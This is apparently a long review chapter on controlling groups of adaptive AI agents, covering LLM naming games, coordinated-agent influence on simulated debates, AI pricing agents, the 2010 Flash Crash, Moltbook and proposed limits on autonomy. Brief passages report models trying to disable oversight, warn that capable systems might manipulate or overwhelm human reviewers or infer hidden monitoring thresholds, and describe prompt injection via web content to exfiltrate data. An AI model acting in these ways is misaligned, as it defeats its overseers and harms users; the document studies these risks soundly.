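*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) describes experiments in which groups of agents, usually 24, played a naming game. In each interaction, two randomly chosen agents each picked a name from a list, usually of ten letters. They gained 100 points if the names matched and lost 50 if they did not. Each agent saw only its own last five interactions, and the prompt did not mention a group. The whole group still settled on one name with each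 of the four models tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three versions of Llama. Groups of up to 200 agents also settled on one name.

Some names won more often than others, even when a single agent had no preference. With the letters Q and M, a Llama 3.1 agent without memory chose each about half the time. After two failures, in which it had played M against Q and then Q against M, an agent chose M 85% of the time. With the letters exchanged, it chose Q only 45% of the time. Repeated interaction turned this asymmetry into a group preference for M, which a test of isolated agents with empty memories would have missed.

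Flint Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always used the name the group had not adopted. In these two-name games, the share of such agents needed to overturn the convention ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which name the group was using. The 2% figure was one agent in a group of 48. In some Llama 3.1 groups, the weaker convention collapsed without any of these agents.

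Barrie and Törnberg (2025) objected in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* that the models may only be repeating what they have read about such games. They showed the rules to 14 models, and most identified a coordination game and gave repeating a successful choice as the best strategy. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) answered in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* that models following a memorised script would keep an established convention, so a minority could not reverse it. That seems right about the reversals, but the objection is stronger against the convergence itself, which is much less surprising if the models learned in training how such games usually end.

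The same researchers and two new colleagues extended this work to very large populations and four other models in *Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026). They found that above a certain group size, the share of committed agents needed no longer depends on size, so the number needed grows in proportion to the group, as the number of control nodes did in Pasqualetti and colleagues' networks. In groups running a DeepSeek model, a committed share of 3% was enough to replace one emotion word with another, but the reverse change took more than 63%. Some changes were impossible at any share.

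A minority can sometimes avoid a high threshold by first moving the group to a third convention and then to the target. This can even allow a change that is impossible by the direct route, but fewer than 10% of routes through one intermediate convention needed a smaller total commitment than the direct route. When a third name was available, withdrawing the committed agents too early let the group settle on that name in 3–13% of cases. A well-meaning overseer could cause the same outcome by accident.

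These games also show that a group's dimension, the number of variables needed to describe its state, need not grow with its population. Flint and colleagues gave each agent a memory of three interactions. With two names, each remembered interaction can take four forms, so an agent with a full memory is in one of 4³ = 64 states. If pairs meet at random, a large group's evolution depends only on the share of agents in each state. The shares sum to one, so 63 numbers are enough whether the group has a thousand agents or a million. Once the group has settled, the shares usually stay constant.

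### Coordinated agents in a simulated debate

*LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (He, Shen et al., 2026) describes simulated online debates among 200 agents whose prompts contained the past stances of real Reddit users. The researchers added 80 agents that argued against the initial majority for 50 rounds. The table shows the final share of the original 200 that held the view the 80 promoted.

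| Topic and promoted view | Without the 80 agents | With the 80 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Against capitalism | 2.0% | 35.2% |
| For Brexit | 8.0% | 29.5% |
| Against abortion | 7.5% | 20.0% |
| Against feminism | 0.0% | 0.5% |

The paper's summary gives the effect as 12.5 to 33.2 percentage points, which leaves out the near-zero result on feminism. He and colleagues attribute the differences between topics to the strength of the original consensus, which they say was weakest on capitalism. That fits poorly with their baseline, in which 89.4% favoured capitalism and only 79.5% favoured feminism. A built-in pull towards the model's own opinion, like the one Probine and colleagues found, might also explain the result, but He and colleagues did not test for one.

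He and colleagues varied the campaign on the topic of abortion. Adding five or 20 agents had no detectable effect, but adding 40 did. The effect of 80 agents nearly vanished when they posted every eighth round instead of every round. If the 80 agents left after ten rounds, the promoted view ended one point higher than without them, and if they left after 30, it ended 5.5 points higher. The researchers call the second outcome equivalent to staying for all 50 rounds, although 5.5 points is less than half of the 12.5 in the main experiment.

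The number of agents that saw the messages mattered at least as much as the number that sent them. In a group of 50, a single campaigning agent whose posts everyone saw raised support for the promoted view from 10.4% to 42.9%. In control terms, adding senders gives the controller more inputs, while showing one sender's posts to everyone connects a single input to every member. The simulated users were also language models, so the experiment is better evidence about groups of AI agents than about people.

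### Groups whose weights also change

Experiments in which several models keep training are rarer, partly because each update takes a lot of computation. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) notes that updating the weights can also damage a model's general abilities. According to *It Takes Workflows to Evolve Better Workflows* (2026), training methods for interacting agents usually fix in advance how the agents interact. These methods therefore leave out one kind of adaptation that control theorists worry about, in which agents change whom they respond to.

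Joint training can produce useful coordination. In *Co-RL* (2026), two or three models from different families trained together, each rewarded for matching the majority answer of another model. Training in groups of three improved all five base models tested. *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (2026) trained small models in shared game worlds. In one game with renewable food, untrained agents used up all six food patches by about step 200. After training, about two agents harvested while the others waited, and two or three patches survived to step 400. But in a cooking game, agents earned high rewards while each did the whole job separately, so a good group score did not prove coordination.

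Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, found a similar ambiguity in markets. They trained Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, to set prices against different rivals, and then let each trained agent play against a copy of itself. To find out how it would respond to a price cut, they cloned a running market, forced one seller in the clone to cut its price by 10%, and compared the two versions. These are results from one training run of each kind:

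| Rival in training | Price (0 = competitive, 1 = monopoly) | Profit (same scale) | Share of a price cut matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of itself, also learning | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0% |
| A program that copied its last price | 1.17 | 0.96 | 0% |
| A program that undercut it | 1.16 | 0.96 | 100% |

Both sides learned only in the first row, where the agents settled on a fixed markup and ignored each other. Prices and profits are almost identical in the other two rows, but if a regulator forced one seller to cut its price, the other would follow in the third row and do nothing in the second. Past outcomes may therefore be a poor guide to how a group will respond to an input. Training against the undercutting rival was also unreliable, producing agents that made a 10% price cut unprofitable in only four of nine runs.

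Tran and Yu also tested models that they only prompted. Most of the models whose notes mentioned price wars never started one when a rival cut its price, so an overseer who relied on those notes would have expected the wrong reaction.

One learning agent can also steer another. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) trained agents to influence how an opponent learned, using only their moves in repeated games. The trained agents led opponents to outcomes that gave the trained agents higher rewards, and in cooperative games to outcomes that were better for both. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and Nasser (2026) found that agents trained against varied partners learned to adapt within a single game, so an opponent could extort them without changing their weights. When both agents could extort each other, they learned to cooperate.

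The largest of these experiments with changing weights used eight models, each with 1 to 3 billion parameters. Liu and Han (2026), in *A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It*, had every model write texts, mixed them into a pool of 2,100, and retrained every model on the pool, for five generations. Each model restarted from its original weights in every generation, so only the text carried over. Common function words such as "the" and "of" fell from 211 to 78 per thousand words, and the writing became harder to predict.

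Although the models have billions of parameters, all eight drifted in nearly the same direction. On a scale where 1 means exactly the same direction, the match between each model's drift and that of the other seven averaged 0.97, or 0.89 with another way of measuring text. These measurements average over hundreds of texts per model, so they could miss changes that differ from text to text.

Liu and Han then tried to change the path by changing what was in the pool. When one model, Phi-2, wrote 90% of it, the others fell about two and a half generations behind in the drift but did not move closer to Phi-2's style. Human writing also slowed the drift. The models were 0.7 generations behind a comparable run without human writing when it filled a quarter of the pool, and 1.7 generations behind when it filled half. Even at half, they continued along almost the same path.

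## Records from markets and platforms run by software

Tran and Yu could copy a running laboratory market and force one seller in the copy to cut its price. Nobody can copy a stock exchange or a petrol station this way, so most field records show only how a system behaved under the inputs people happened to choose.

It can be impossible to tell from such a record whether the inputs mattered. Suppose a price deviates from its reference value by x, a regulator sets an input u, and

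x(t+1) = a·x(t) + b·u(t)

The regulator always sets u = −0.4x, and an observer sees every deviation shrink by 20% a step. If a = 1.2 and b = 1, deviations would grow by 20% a step without the regulator. If a = 0.8 and b = 0, the regulator's input has no effect and the price settles by itself. Both cases produce the same record. If the regulator never acts, the record contains no information about b, so the observer can't tell whether the regulator could have steered the market.

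To find out, the observer needs an input that changed for a reason unrelated to the price. Such changes occasionally happen by accident or because of a decision made elsewhere, and they produce the most informative parts of the field records.

### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged within minutes and recovered almost as fast. According to the US stock market regulator, the SEC (2010), at 2:40 p.m. the Dow Jones index was 3.9% below the previous day's close. It was 9.2% below that close between 2:45 and 2:47, and 5.0% below it at 3:00.

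The staffs of the SEC and the futures regulator, the CFTC, investigated the crash together. Their report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), traces it to the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large US companies. Worries about European government debt had already unsettled traders. By 2:30 p.m., the value of standing offers to buy E-minis had fallen from nearly $6 billion in the early morning to $2.65 billion. At 2:32, a mutual fund company, which officials identified as Waddell & Reed, started a program to sell 75,000 contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The program's fixed rule was to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

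The table is based on the official report, except for the low in Accenture's shares, which comes from CME Group, the owner of the exchange where the E-mini trades.

| Time (p.m., New York) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The fund's program starts selling |
| 2:41–2:44 | The E-mini falls by about 3% |
| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | The E-mini falls by another 1.7%, to 1,056 points |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange's software halts E-mini trading for five seconds |
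| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price soon starts to rise |
| 2:47:54 | Shares in the consulting firm Accenture trade at one cent |
| 2:51 | The fund's program stops selling |
| 3:00 | Most shares are back near their usual values |

High-frequency traders, whose programs trade very quickly and hold only small positions, bought many of the first contracts. They built up holdings of about 3,300, then sold about 2,000 between 2:41 and 2:44. In the last 15 seconds before the halt they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings, because they were mostly passing the same contracts back and forth. The fund's 9% rule counted these trades as ordinary volume, so they could trigger as many as 2,400 further sales, twelve times the number of contracts these traders had added to their holdings.

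The crash did not require programs that learn. The fund's rule was fixed, and *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues) found that the relationship between high-frequency traders' holdings and prices did not change during the crash, though it did for the slower intermediaries in the study. Many trading programs of that time followed fixed rules, so the crash is good evidence that programs can form a destructive feedback loop, but weak evidence about agents that adapt.

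A second crisis followed in individual shares. Many firms had set their systems to pause after extreme price moves so that people could judge whether the prices were errors, how much the firm might lose, and whether there had been a disaster they had not yet heard about. Many left the market. Others traded by hand but could follow only some of their usual shares, because volume had risen nearly tenfold. Returning decisions to people had at first removed buyers, and with so few offers left, some shares traded at a cent and others at $100,000. The New York Stock Exchange also slowed trading in Accenture, but orders went to other exchanges, where the price continued to fall. After the market closed, the exchanges agreed to cancel more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% away from their earlier values.

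Researchers still dispute the cause of the crash. In 2015 the US government accused Navinder Sarao, a futures trader in London, of contributing to it by "spoofing", which means placing orders that one intends to cancel. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), Sarao admitted the allegations and had to pay more than $38 million. His main program ran for over four hours on the day of the crash, and its orders made up 20–29% of all E-mini sell orders. But it cancelled them at 2:40, shortly before the steepest fall.

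Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin's *The Flash Crash* (2016) concludes that Sarao's orders are highly unlikely to have caused the crash. They analysed the E-mini order book at millisecond resolution and found that sell orders as far above the current price as his had almost no relationship to later prices. Their data fitted the official explanation, a large and badly executed sale in a nervous market. They couldn't rule out that some trading programs reacted to Sarao's orders, because outsiders don't have those programs' specifications and can't rerun the day's trading.

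Another explanation concerns traders who keep the prices of equivalent assets aligned across exchanges. In INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, Bart Yueshen describes research with Albert Menkveld showing that this activity broke down just before the crash. The fund sold most of its contracts after that, when it could reach only the buyers on one exchange. Yueshen writes that the true cause is still unknown. Better data might not settle such questions. *AI ethics and systemic risks in finance* reports that after a smaller crash in US government bonds in October 2014, officials had records of individual participants' trades and still found no clear single cause.

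The price began to recover almost as soon as trading resumed after the five-second halt, but Aldrich and colleagues doubt that this shows the halt worked. Reports of trades in a fund that tracks the same index had been arriving later and later. When the delay reached 90 seconds, shortly after the halt, the reports began to carry a label marking them as late, and the recovery started immediately afterwards. Traders may have returned because they could now see which prices were out of date. Aldrich and colleagues call this explanation preliminary and accept that the halt may also have been necessary.

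The people with the most influence were probably those who chose the fund's settings. In an earlier sale of at least this size, the same fund had combined manual trading with programs that took account of price and time, and it took more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts. On 6 May it sold the same number in 20 minutes. The earlier sale shows that people could have chosen a slower method beforehand. They could hardly have made that choice during the sale, when the E-mini lost more than 5% in four and a half minutes. The market was under more stress on 6 May, however, so the comparison doesn't prove that selling more slowly would have prevented the crash.

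### Price jumps that end before anyone can react

The physicist Neil Johnson and colleagues looked for much shorter events in *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012), the preprint of work they published in 2013. They reported 18,520 crashes and spikes in share prices between 2006 and 2011, or about 14 per trading day, each lasting less than 1.5 seconds. According to Gizmodo's *A new digital world is emerging that's too fast for us*, an event counted only if the price moved at least ten times in a row in the same direction and changed by more than 0.8%.

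Crashes were especially frequent at durations below 0.65 seconds, and spikes at durations below 0.95 seconds. Johnson and colleagues interpreted this as an abrupt transition from a market of people and machines to one of machines alone.

Prices alone can't confirm that interpretation, because they don't identify the traders. Germany's Xetra exchange introduced a marker for orders from trading programs, but US markets had no equivalent, according to *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes*. In *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025) offer an explanation that doesn't depend on who is trading. They studied 100 heavily traded US shares in each of two years and found 526 events in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. The largest jumps tended to occur when there had been little trading, and the gap between the best offers to buy and sell usually widened before an event.

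Many of the events came just after the main trading session opened or closed, when traders cancel many of their offers. If few offers remain near the current price, one order from a person or a program can move the price a long way. Single large orders triggered 60% of the events in 2007 and 2008. Henrichs and colleagues argue that the events are too short and isolated to suggest a chain of programs reacting to one another, though they don't exclude other mechanisms.

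The counts also depend heavily on unusual days. On 28 January 2021 alone, American Airlines shares had 444 events during a short squeeze, in which traders who had bet on a falling price had to buy as it rose. Without those 444 events, the 2021 total is still almost twice the 2014 total, but the two samples included some different shares.

No person can react fast enough to correct a price jump that lasts 1.5 seconds. But exchanges and regulators can influence how often such jumps occur, because they set the rules for placing and canceling offers. If Henrichs and colleagues are right, rules that kept more offers in the market would make the jumps rarer. Their data aren't enough to test this, because many things besides the rules changed between 2007 and 2021.

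### Pricing software at German petrol stations

People have far more time to respond to price changes at petrol stations than to market crashes. In the study of German stations, margins rose only where both of two local rivals had switched to pricing software. The study also gives better evidence about cause than the crashes do.

Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, didn't know which stations had bought the software, or when, so they searched detailed price records for structural breaks, dates on which a station's pricing abruptly changed in ways associated with algorithmic pricing. Most of the breaks occurred around the time the software became widely available in 2017. A break could still have had another cause, such as a new manager.

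Simply comparing stations with and without breaks could mislead, because owners choose when to adopt the software. If an owner adopted it because they expected demand to rise, margins might have risen anyway. Assad and colleagues therefore used adoption by a brand's headquarters to predict adoption by its stations. A headquarters decision affects stations in many towns and doesn't depend on conditions in any one of them, so an observer can treat it as an outside change. The method could still fail if headquarters changed something else about pricing at the same time.

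In a 2020 working paper, Assad and colleagues estimated that margins rose 28% in two-station markets where both stations adopted the software. A station that had earned 8 cents a litre would then earn about 10. They revised the paper several times before publication, so the 28% is best read as an early estimate. The main pattern remained in the January 2021 version, where they found an increase only for stations with local competitors. If the software merely predicted demand better, stations without competitors should have gained too.

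It is less clear whether the software learned. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023), a summary by two of the researchers, describes a general shift from pricing software with fixed rules to software that uses AI. In the working paper, the researchers likewise attributed their results to "AI adoption", while the summary of the published article refers to "algorithmic pricing". The broader term seems safer, because the researchers inferred the software's presence from prices and did not examine its code. A fixed rule that matched every price cut could also have discouraged competition.

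Owners could presumably have overruled or removed the software at any time, but those whose margins had risen had little reason to. A regulator had a reason to act but couldn't easily see which stations used the software. The unchanged margins in markets with one adopter suggest that forcing one of two rivals to price by hand might be enough to restore competition. But a market where one station has never used the software may differ from one where a station stops using it, especially if the remaining program has adapted to high prices. These records include no test of forcing a station to go back to pricing by hand.

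### Moltbook and the people behind its agents

In late January 2026, language-model agents began to interact in public on a much larger scale than in any laboratory. Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, opened on 28 January and had more than 150,000 registered agents within three days. Agents appeared to found a religion called Crustafarianism, write manifestos against humanity and invent a secret language. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to find out how much of this came from the agents themselves.

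People had ways to intervene on Moltbook. The site's database was unprotected, and security researchers who examined it found about 17,000 human accounts behind a claimed 1.5 million agents. The flaw also let people post as any agent. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes how operators wrote the files that set an agent's beliefs, style and topics, and how people bypassed the site's checks to run spam campaigns. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) treats Moltbook as a society with no human users in the loop, but that assumption looks unsafe. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026), which studied the site's first three and a half days, could not verify that all the posts came from autonomous agents.

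Li used the timing of posts to distinguish autonomous agents from those influenced by people. Most agents woke on a schedule, typically every four hours or more, and then decided whether to post. Li measured how regularly each agent posted by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between its posts by the average gap. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give about 0.2, while gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours give about 1.3. Li classified agents below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as influenced by people.

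| Li's category | Share of classified agents |
|---|---|
| Autonomous | 15.3% |
| Ambiguous | 29.9% |
| Human-influenced | 54.8% |

These shares describe only the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, fewer than a fifth of the 55,932 in the data. They also depend on the assumption that irregular timing comes from people. An agent that wakes every four hours and posts at random a quarter of the time scores about 0.87, which counts as ambiguous even if nobody intervenes. If its posts also come in bursts, it can score above 1. Conversely, an agent that posts advertisements on a regular schedule because its operator ordered it to will count as autonomous.

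The main check on the method is a 44-hour shutdown at the start of February, after which every agent needed new access credentials. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li attributes this to regular agents returning later because their owners first had to notice the outage. But Li also reports that the share of autonomous agents rose from 9.2% before the shutdown to 47.9% in the days after it, and says these agents came back before people did because they needed no manual reconfiguration. The two explanations contradict each other, so the method has much weaker support than Li suggests.

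Li examined six viral topics and traced none to a clearly autonomous agent. Timing could classify the agents that started four of the topics, and three were irregular and one was ambiguous. This is weak evidence against autonomous origins, because four agents drawn at random from all the classified agents would include no autonomous ones about 51% of the time. The decline of the topics after the shutdown is somewhat better evidence. Posts against humanity fell from 0.43% to 0.06% of the total, as expected if a few people had been prompting them, although a passing fashion could produce the same decline. The source of one topic, "my human", is much clearer, because the phrase appears in the instructions the site gave the agents.

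A few people could dominate the site for a short time. Four accounts wrote 32% of all comments, almost entirely on 5 February. When several of them commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart. Their share then dropped to 0.5%, which Li attributes to action by the platform.

Most agents on Moltbook had little influence on one another. About 94% of comments were direct replies to a post, with no further exchange, and when one agent commented on another's post, the second agent commented on one of the first agent's posts only about 1% of the time. Mutual adaptation needs influence in both directions, so Moltbook in this period was a weak example of it despite its size.

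*MoltNet* (2026), which followed 148,000 agents for a month, found more signs of adaptation. Agents posted more after receiving many upvotes, and their later posts moved away from the personality their operators had given them. But an operator who saw a popular post could have told the agent to write more, and the site's public record would look the same.

A typical Moltbook operator could have read everything their agents wrote before it appeared. Li's data contain about 674,000 posts and comments over two weeks, an average of about three a day for each of the 17,000 human accounts, though the load was very uneven. So where agents acted without supervision, the most likely reason is that people chose to leave them alone. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) shows how easily an operator can make that choice. One of its configurations told an agent to act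 on its own judgment without waiting for human input. Another told the agent to keep no memory between sessions, which, if it obeyed, would prevent it from adapting through its notes.

Changes to the platform's constraints and instructions give the clearest evidence of what could be steered. According to *Form Without Function* (2026), hard constraints changed the agents' behaviour overnight, while agents largely ignored softer guidance. Changes in instructions altered the number of posts and comments, the amount of spam and the use of upvotes, but the agents' flattering tone, uniform vocabulary and similar identities stayed the same. *Form Without Function* attributes these traits to the underlying models, so the companies that train the models may be able to change the traits even though the platform could not.

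## Proposed limits on adaptive multi-agent systems

Most proposals for limiting groups of adaptive agents call for hard constraints, like those that were effective on Moltbook. Some put a person back between the agents. Others limit when the agents learn, whom they affect, how fast they act or what they can do. Another approach surrounds the agents with a controller that engineers have proved stable.

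### Requiring human approval

In *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025), Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues distinguish three levels of autonomy. A system at level 1 pursues objectives that people have set. At level 2 it also adapts to changes in its environment, and at level 3 it develops objectives of its own. Adewumi and colleagues would forbid level 3 without "responsible human oversight". Their 12 arguments range from job losses to human extinction, and they cite experiments in which advanced models tried to disable oversight after researchers strongly nudged them towards a goal.

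They also cite a count of AI incidents reported in the press, which stayed below 100 for seven years and rose above 600 after early 2023. That rise partly reflects wider use of AI and more reporting about it, so it is weak evidence about autonomy.

A ban on level 3 would not have affected the GPT-4 pricing agents, which were at level 2. People had given them their objective, and their high prices came from how they adapted to each other.

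Critics say human involvement is a bottleneck. Adewumi and colleagues reply that removing people would leave them redundant and without a sense of value. That is a reason to want oversight, but it doesn't make oversight faster. Adewumi and colleagues leave the form of oversight to developers and other stakeholders in each field.

*AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (Osogami, 2025) proposes a cap on how many actions an agent may take before a person intervenes. If experience shows that all sequences of T − 1 actions carry very low risk, a regulator may allow sequences of T. The count could leave out actions with negligible outside effects, such as generating single words while reasoning. Developers would submit a list of permitted actions, a proposed cap and evidence that shorter sequences are safe.

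Osogami counts actions because they are easy to record, whereas nobody can observe the full state of an open environment. But to show with 95% confidence that disasters occur in fewer than one run in a million, a developer would need about three million runs without one. Short runs can also miss a problem that grows slowly. A price deviation of 0.01 that grows by 20% with every action is still below 0.1 after 12 actions, but exceeds 1 after 26. Raising the cap one action at a time would reveal this growth gradually, if someone is measuring the right price.

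Osogami would limit a group of agents by capping the size of a graph that links each action to the actions it leads to. A central controller can track this graph, and agents that knowingly collaborate can report their actions to each other. Osogami has no solution for agents that collaborate by chance. These probably include the pricing agents, since they coordinated only through their prices.

Osogami intends the cap to slow the spread of autonomous agents. Ellen and Landry argue that no amount of approval could make self-sustaining machinery safe, so anyone persuaded by them would want it banned outright.

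One objection to all these rules is that approval becomes a formality when there are too many requests. A reviewer who spends a minute on each request can handle 480 in an eight-hour day. If a thousand agents each make ten requests a day, a firm needs 21 such reviewers, or one who spends less than three seconds on each request.

Supporters of oversight largely accept this. In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Tomašev and others expect that real-time human oversight "will often be impossible", so they want guardrails in place beforehand. In the later *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues still want people to verify actions that affect the real world, but warn that a highly capable system might try to overwhelm or manipulate its reviewers.

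One reply is to match approval to risk. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) proposes letting AI handle routine tasks, such as data entry, on its own. People would supervise its decisions in moderate-risk tasks, such as content moderation, and make the final decision in high-risk ones, such as surgery. If only 1% of the 10,000 daily requests were high-risk, one reviewer could spend nearly five minutes on each. This works well when the danger lies in single actions, but less well when agents interact, because a one-cent price rise is low-risk, yet a long series of them can add up to a monopoly price.

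Liu and Xu also require that human decisions change the outcome. A doctor who rejects an AI's diagnosis, for example, must be able to correct it. An organisation could check whether its reviewers are still paying attention by mixing in requests they should refuse, as airports do when they insert fake images of weapons into luggage scans.

People could also approve rules in advance instead of individual actions. That takes far fewer decisions, but the people who write the rules have to foresee how the agents will adapt to them.

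### Limiting when agents learn

An agent that doesn't change between reviews is easier to oversee because earlier test results still apply to it. But freezing its weights isn't enough, because agents can also adapt through their notes, as the GPT-4 sellers did. The notes would have to be frozen too, or erased at set times.

An operator can also schedule when agents learn instead of stopping them from learning. Suppose that in the two-route traffic game all drivers learn at once, and each round multiplies a small gap from equilibrium by −2. If only a randomly chosen quarter of them may update in each round, the group's correction falls from 3 times the gap to 0.75 times, so the gap shrinks by 75% a round. But slower learning doesn't remove every instability, as the example of the two imitating sellers showed.

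As part of a larger scheme, Tomašev and colleagues propose limiting agents' learning by recertifying them periodically and, in an emergency, disabling the tools they use to modify themselves. Regulators can't ignore learning because, as Osogami explains, an agent that finds a good plan through a long search can train itself to produce the whole plan in a single step. A limit on how much computation the agent may use while running would then no longer restrain it.

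Frozen agents can't respond to a new kind of fraud or a sudden change in demand. A rival that keeps learning may also exploit them, since planning against an opponent that never changes is computationally easy. A firm would have good reason to resist a freeze that didn't bind its competitors.

### Limiting which agents interact

Tomašev and colleagues argue that artificial general intelligence might first appear in a network of specialised agents, a possibility they call "patchwork AGI". For example, four agents could together write a financial report that none of them could write alone. One agent could assign a second to search for company filings, a third to extract the figures and a fourth to analyse them.

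*Virtual Agent Economies* proposes keeping AI agents that adapt to one another in a sandbox economy, a set of digital markets with controlled connections to the outside. The sandbox's *permeability* is how much events inside and outside it can influence each other. Firewalls would separate sub-markets within the sandbox. For example, an agent that runs code would have to send requests to one that provides data through a slow, monitored gateway.

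A small calculation shows why this could help. Suppose ten sellers each move their price deviation halfway towards 0.2 times the sum of the other nine. Their total then grows by 40% a step. If a firewall divides them into two groups of five that can't see each other, the total in each group shrinks by 10% a step. A gateway can let some influence through and the deviations will still die out, as long as a seller in the other group has less than a fifth of the influence of one in the same group. So the sandbox doesn't have to be sealed, but someone has to know how much influence gets through. Similarly, Leonte and colleagues found that learning settles more easily in sparse networks.

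The main drawback of these limits is that they make agent markets less useful. An agent market is valuable because it affects the real economy, but harm could spread through any channel that connects the two. Safety checks also take time and computation, which gives unsafe agents an advantage. Tomašev and colleagues suggest safety certificates that let certified agents charge more. They would also link every agent to a legal owner and require agents to put down a deposit before taking on high-stakes tasks, which they would lose if they acted maliciously or negligently. None of these measures binds an agent whose owner keeps it outside the sandbox, and Tomašev and colleagues say developers still need to build and test prototypes of such markets.

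In *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues propose restricting both individual agents and the links between them. Every agent would have a clear limit on what it can see and do. For instance, no agent should have access to private user data, untrusted web content and unrestricted outside communication at once, because an attacker could plant instructions in the web content to make the agent send out the data. Their evidence consists mostly of analogies with organisms, firms and markets, in which individually limited members achieve a great deal together. They accept that such systems will have less general ability for the same amount of computation.

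One objection to the proposed limits is that simple agents can produce chaotic or unexpected behaviour as a group. Proponents reply that people can read messages between agents much more easily than they can interpret activity inside a large model. Another objection is that a coordinator with access to everything would recreate the powerful single system that proponents want to avoid. They reply that designers can restrict coordinators too, or use several that check each other.

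The reply about messages is less convincing when agents coordinate through their ordinary actions. The pricing agents were already tightly bounded, and a log of everything that passed between them would have contained only prices. Hyland and colleagues also say they mainly mean limits on capability, not on the ability to learn. An agent with a very narrow job may still adapt quickly to others.

### Slowing agents down

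Slower agents give people more time to react and, by the data-rate theorem, reduce how much information an overseer needs per second. Tomašev and colleagues propose limits on how often fast-moving agents may act and a very small tax on each interaction between agents. At a tenth of a cent per message, an agent that sends ten messages a day would pay one cent a day, while one that sends a million would pay $1,000. They acknowledge that such taxes have drawbacks. For example, the tax would also fall on useful messages.

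The proposal also includes automatic circuit breakers, which slow or stop activity when a warning sign crosses a threshold. The signs might include volatile prices, a sudden rise in transactions or one group taking over most of the computing power. The response would start with higher fees or rate limits in one sub-market and could extend to pausing all non-essential activity. A halt must also stop any work the agents have delegated, so the system would need to track every sub-task.

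Stock exchanges have used such halts for decades, with mixed results. Whether the five-second halt in the Flash Crash helped is still disputed. A halt may even speed up the fall it is meant to stop, because traders who expect the market to close soon have a reason to sell first, which pushes the price closer to the threshold. Economists call this the *magnet effect*.

China's experience in January 2016 fits that description. Under a new rule, a 5% fall in the main index paused trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. The index hit both thresholds on the rule's first day, 4 January. On 7 January it hit both within half an hour of opening, including the 15-minute pause. The regulator suspended the rule that night and acknowledged a magnet effect.

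In the United States, trading stopped for 15 minutes on four days in March 2020, each time after the S&P 500 index had fallen by 7%, but the index never reached the next threshold of 13%. The thresholds were six percentage points apart in the United States and two in China, which may partly explain why the outcomes differed. Neither case shows what the market would have done without a halt.

Programs that learn could make the magnet effect worse. After several halts, they would have data on what comes before one, and each could gain by selling slightly earlier than the others. Tomašev and colleagues want to hide the details of monitoring from the agents, but agents might infer a threshold from past halts. A fee that rises gradually may be a better first response, because traders would have no single threshold to sell ahead of.

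### Restricting actions

An overseer can sometimes improve results for everyone by taking an option away. The mathematician Dietrich Braess described the best-known example in 1968.

Suppose 4,000 drivers travel from Start to End, either through A or through B. The road from Start to A takes T/100 minutes, where T is the number of drivers on it, and the road from A to End always takes 45 minutes. On the other route, the road from Start to B always takes 45 minutes, and the road from B to End takes T/100 minutes. The drivers split evenly, and each journey takes 2,000/100 + 45 = 65 minutes.

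Now a new link opens between A and B that takes no time to cross. The first driver to use it arrives in about 40 minutes, so others follow until all 4,000 drive from Start to A, cross to B and continue to End, which takes 40 + 0 + 40 = 80 minutes. *Braess's Paradox as a Routing Problem* shows that a single driver who went back to an old route would need 85 minutes, so nobody gains by switching. Closing the link would save everyone 15 minutes.

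Nagurney and Nagurney (2020) point out in *The Braess Paradox* that the paradox occurs only when users choose independently and don't cooperate. The authority that closes the link doesn't have to pay drivers or know how they make decisions, but it does need to know how many drivers there are.

| Drivers | Minutes with the link open | Minutes with the link closed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 | 50 |
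| 3,000 | 60 | 60 |
| 4,000 | 80 | 65 |

*Toward a Self-Learning Governance Loop for Competitive Multi-Attribute MAS* (Pernpeintner, 2021) describes software that learns which actions to forbid. It predicts each agent's next action from counts of what that agent has done in each situation. It then forbids the actions with the highest expected harm until the predicted harm falls below a limit. Pernpeintner tested the software in a simulated smart home, where it had to keep the heating off while the window was open. If the heating and window were each set at random, the heating would be on with the window open 25% of the time. The software reduced this share substantially, and it needed fewer restrictions as it learned.

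However, the simulated agents had fixed policies, so the test doesn't show what happens when agents adapt to the restrictions. The method also becomes impractical for large groups, because it requires checking every combination of the agents' actions. If each agent has six possible actions, ten agents have about 60 million combinations and 20 agents have nearly 4 quadrillion.

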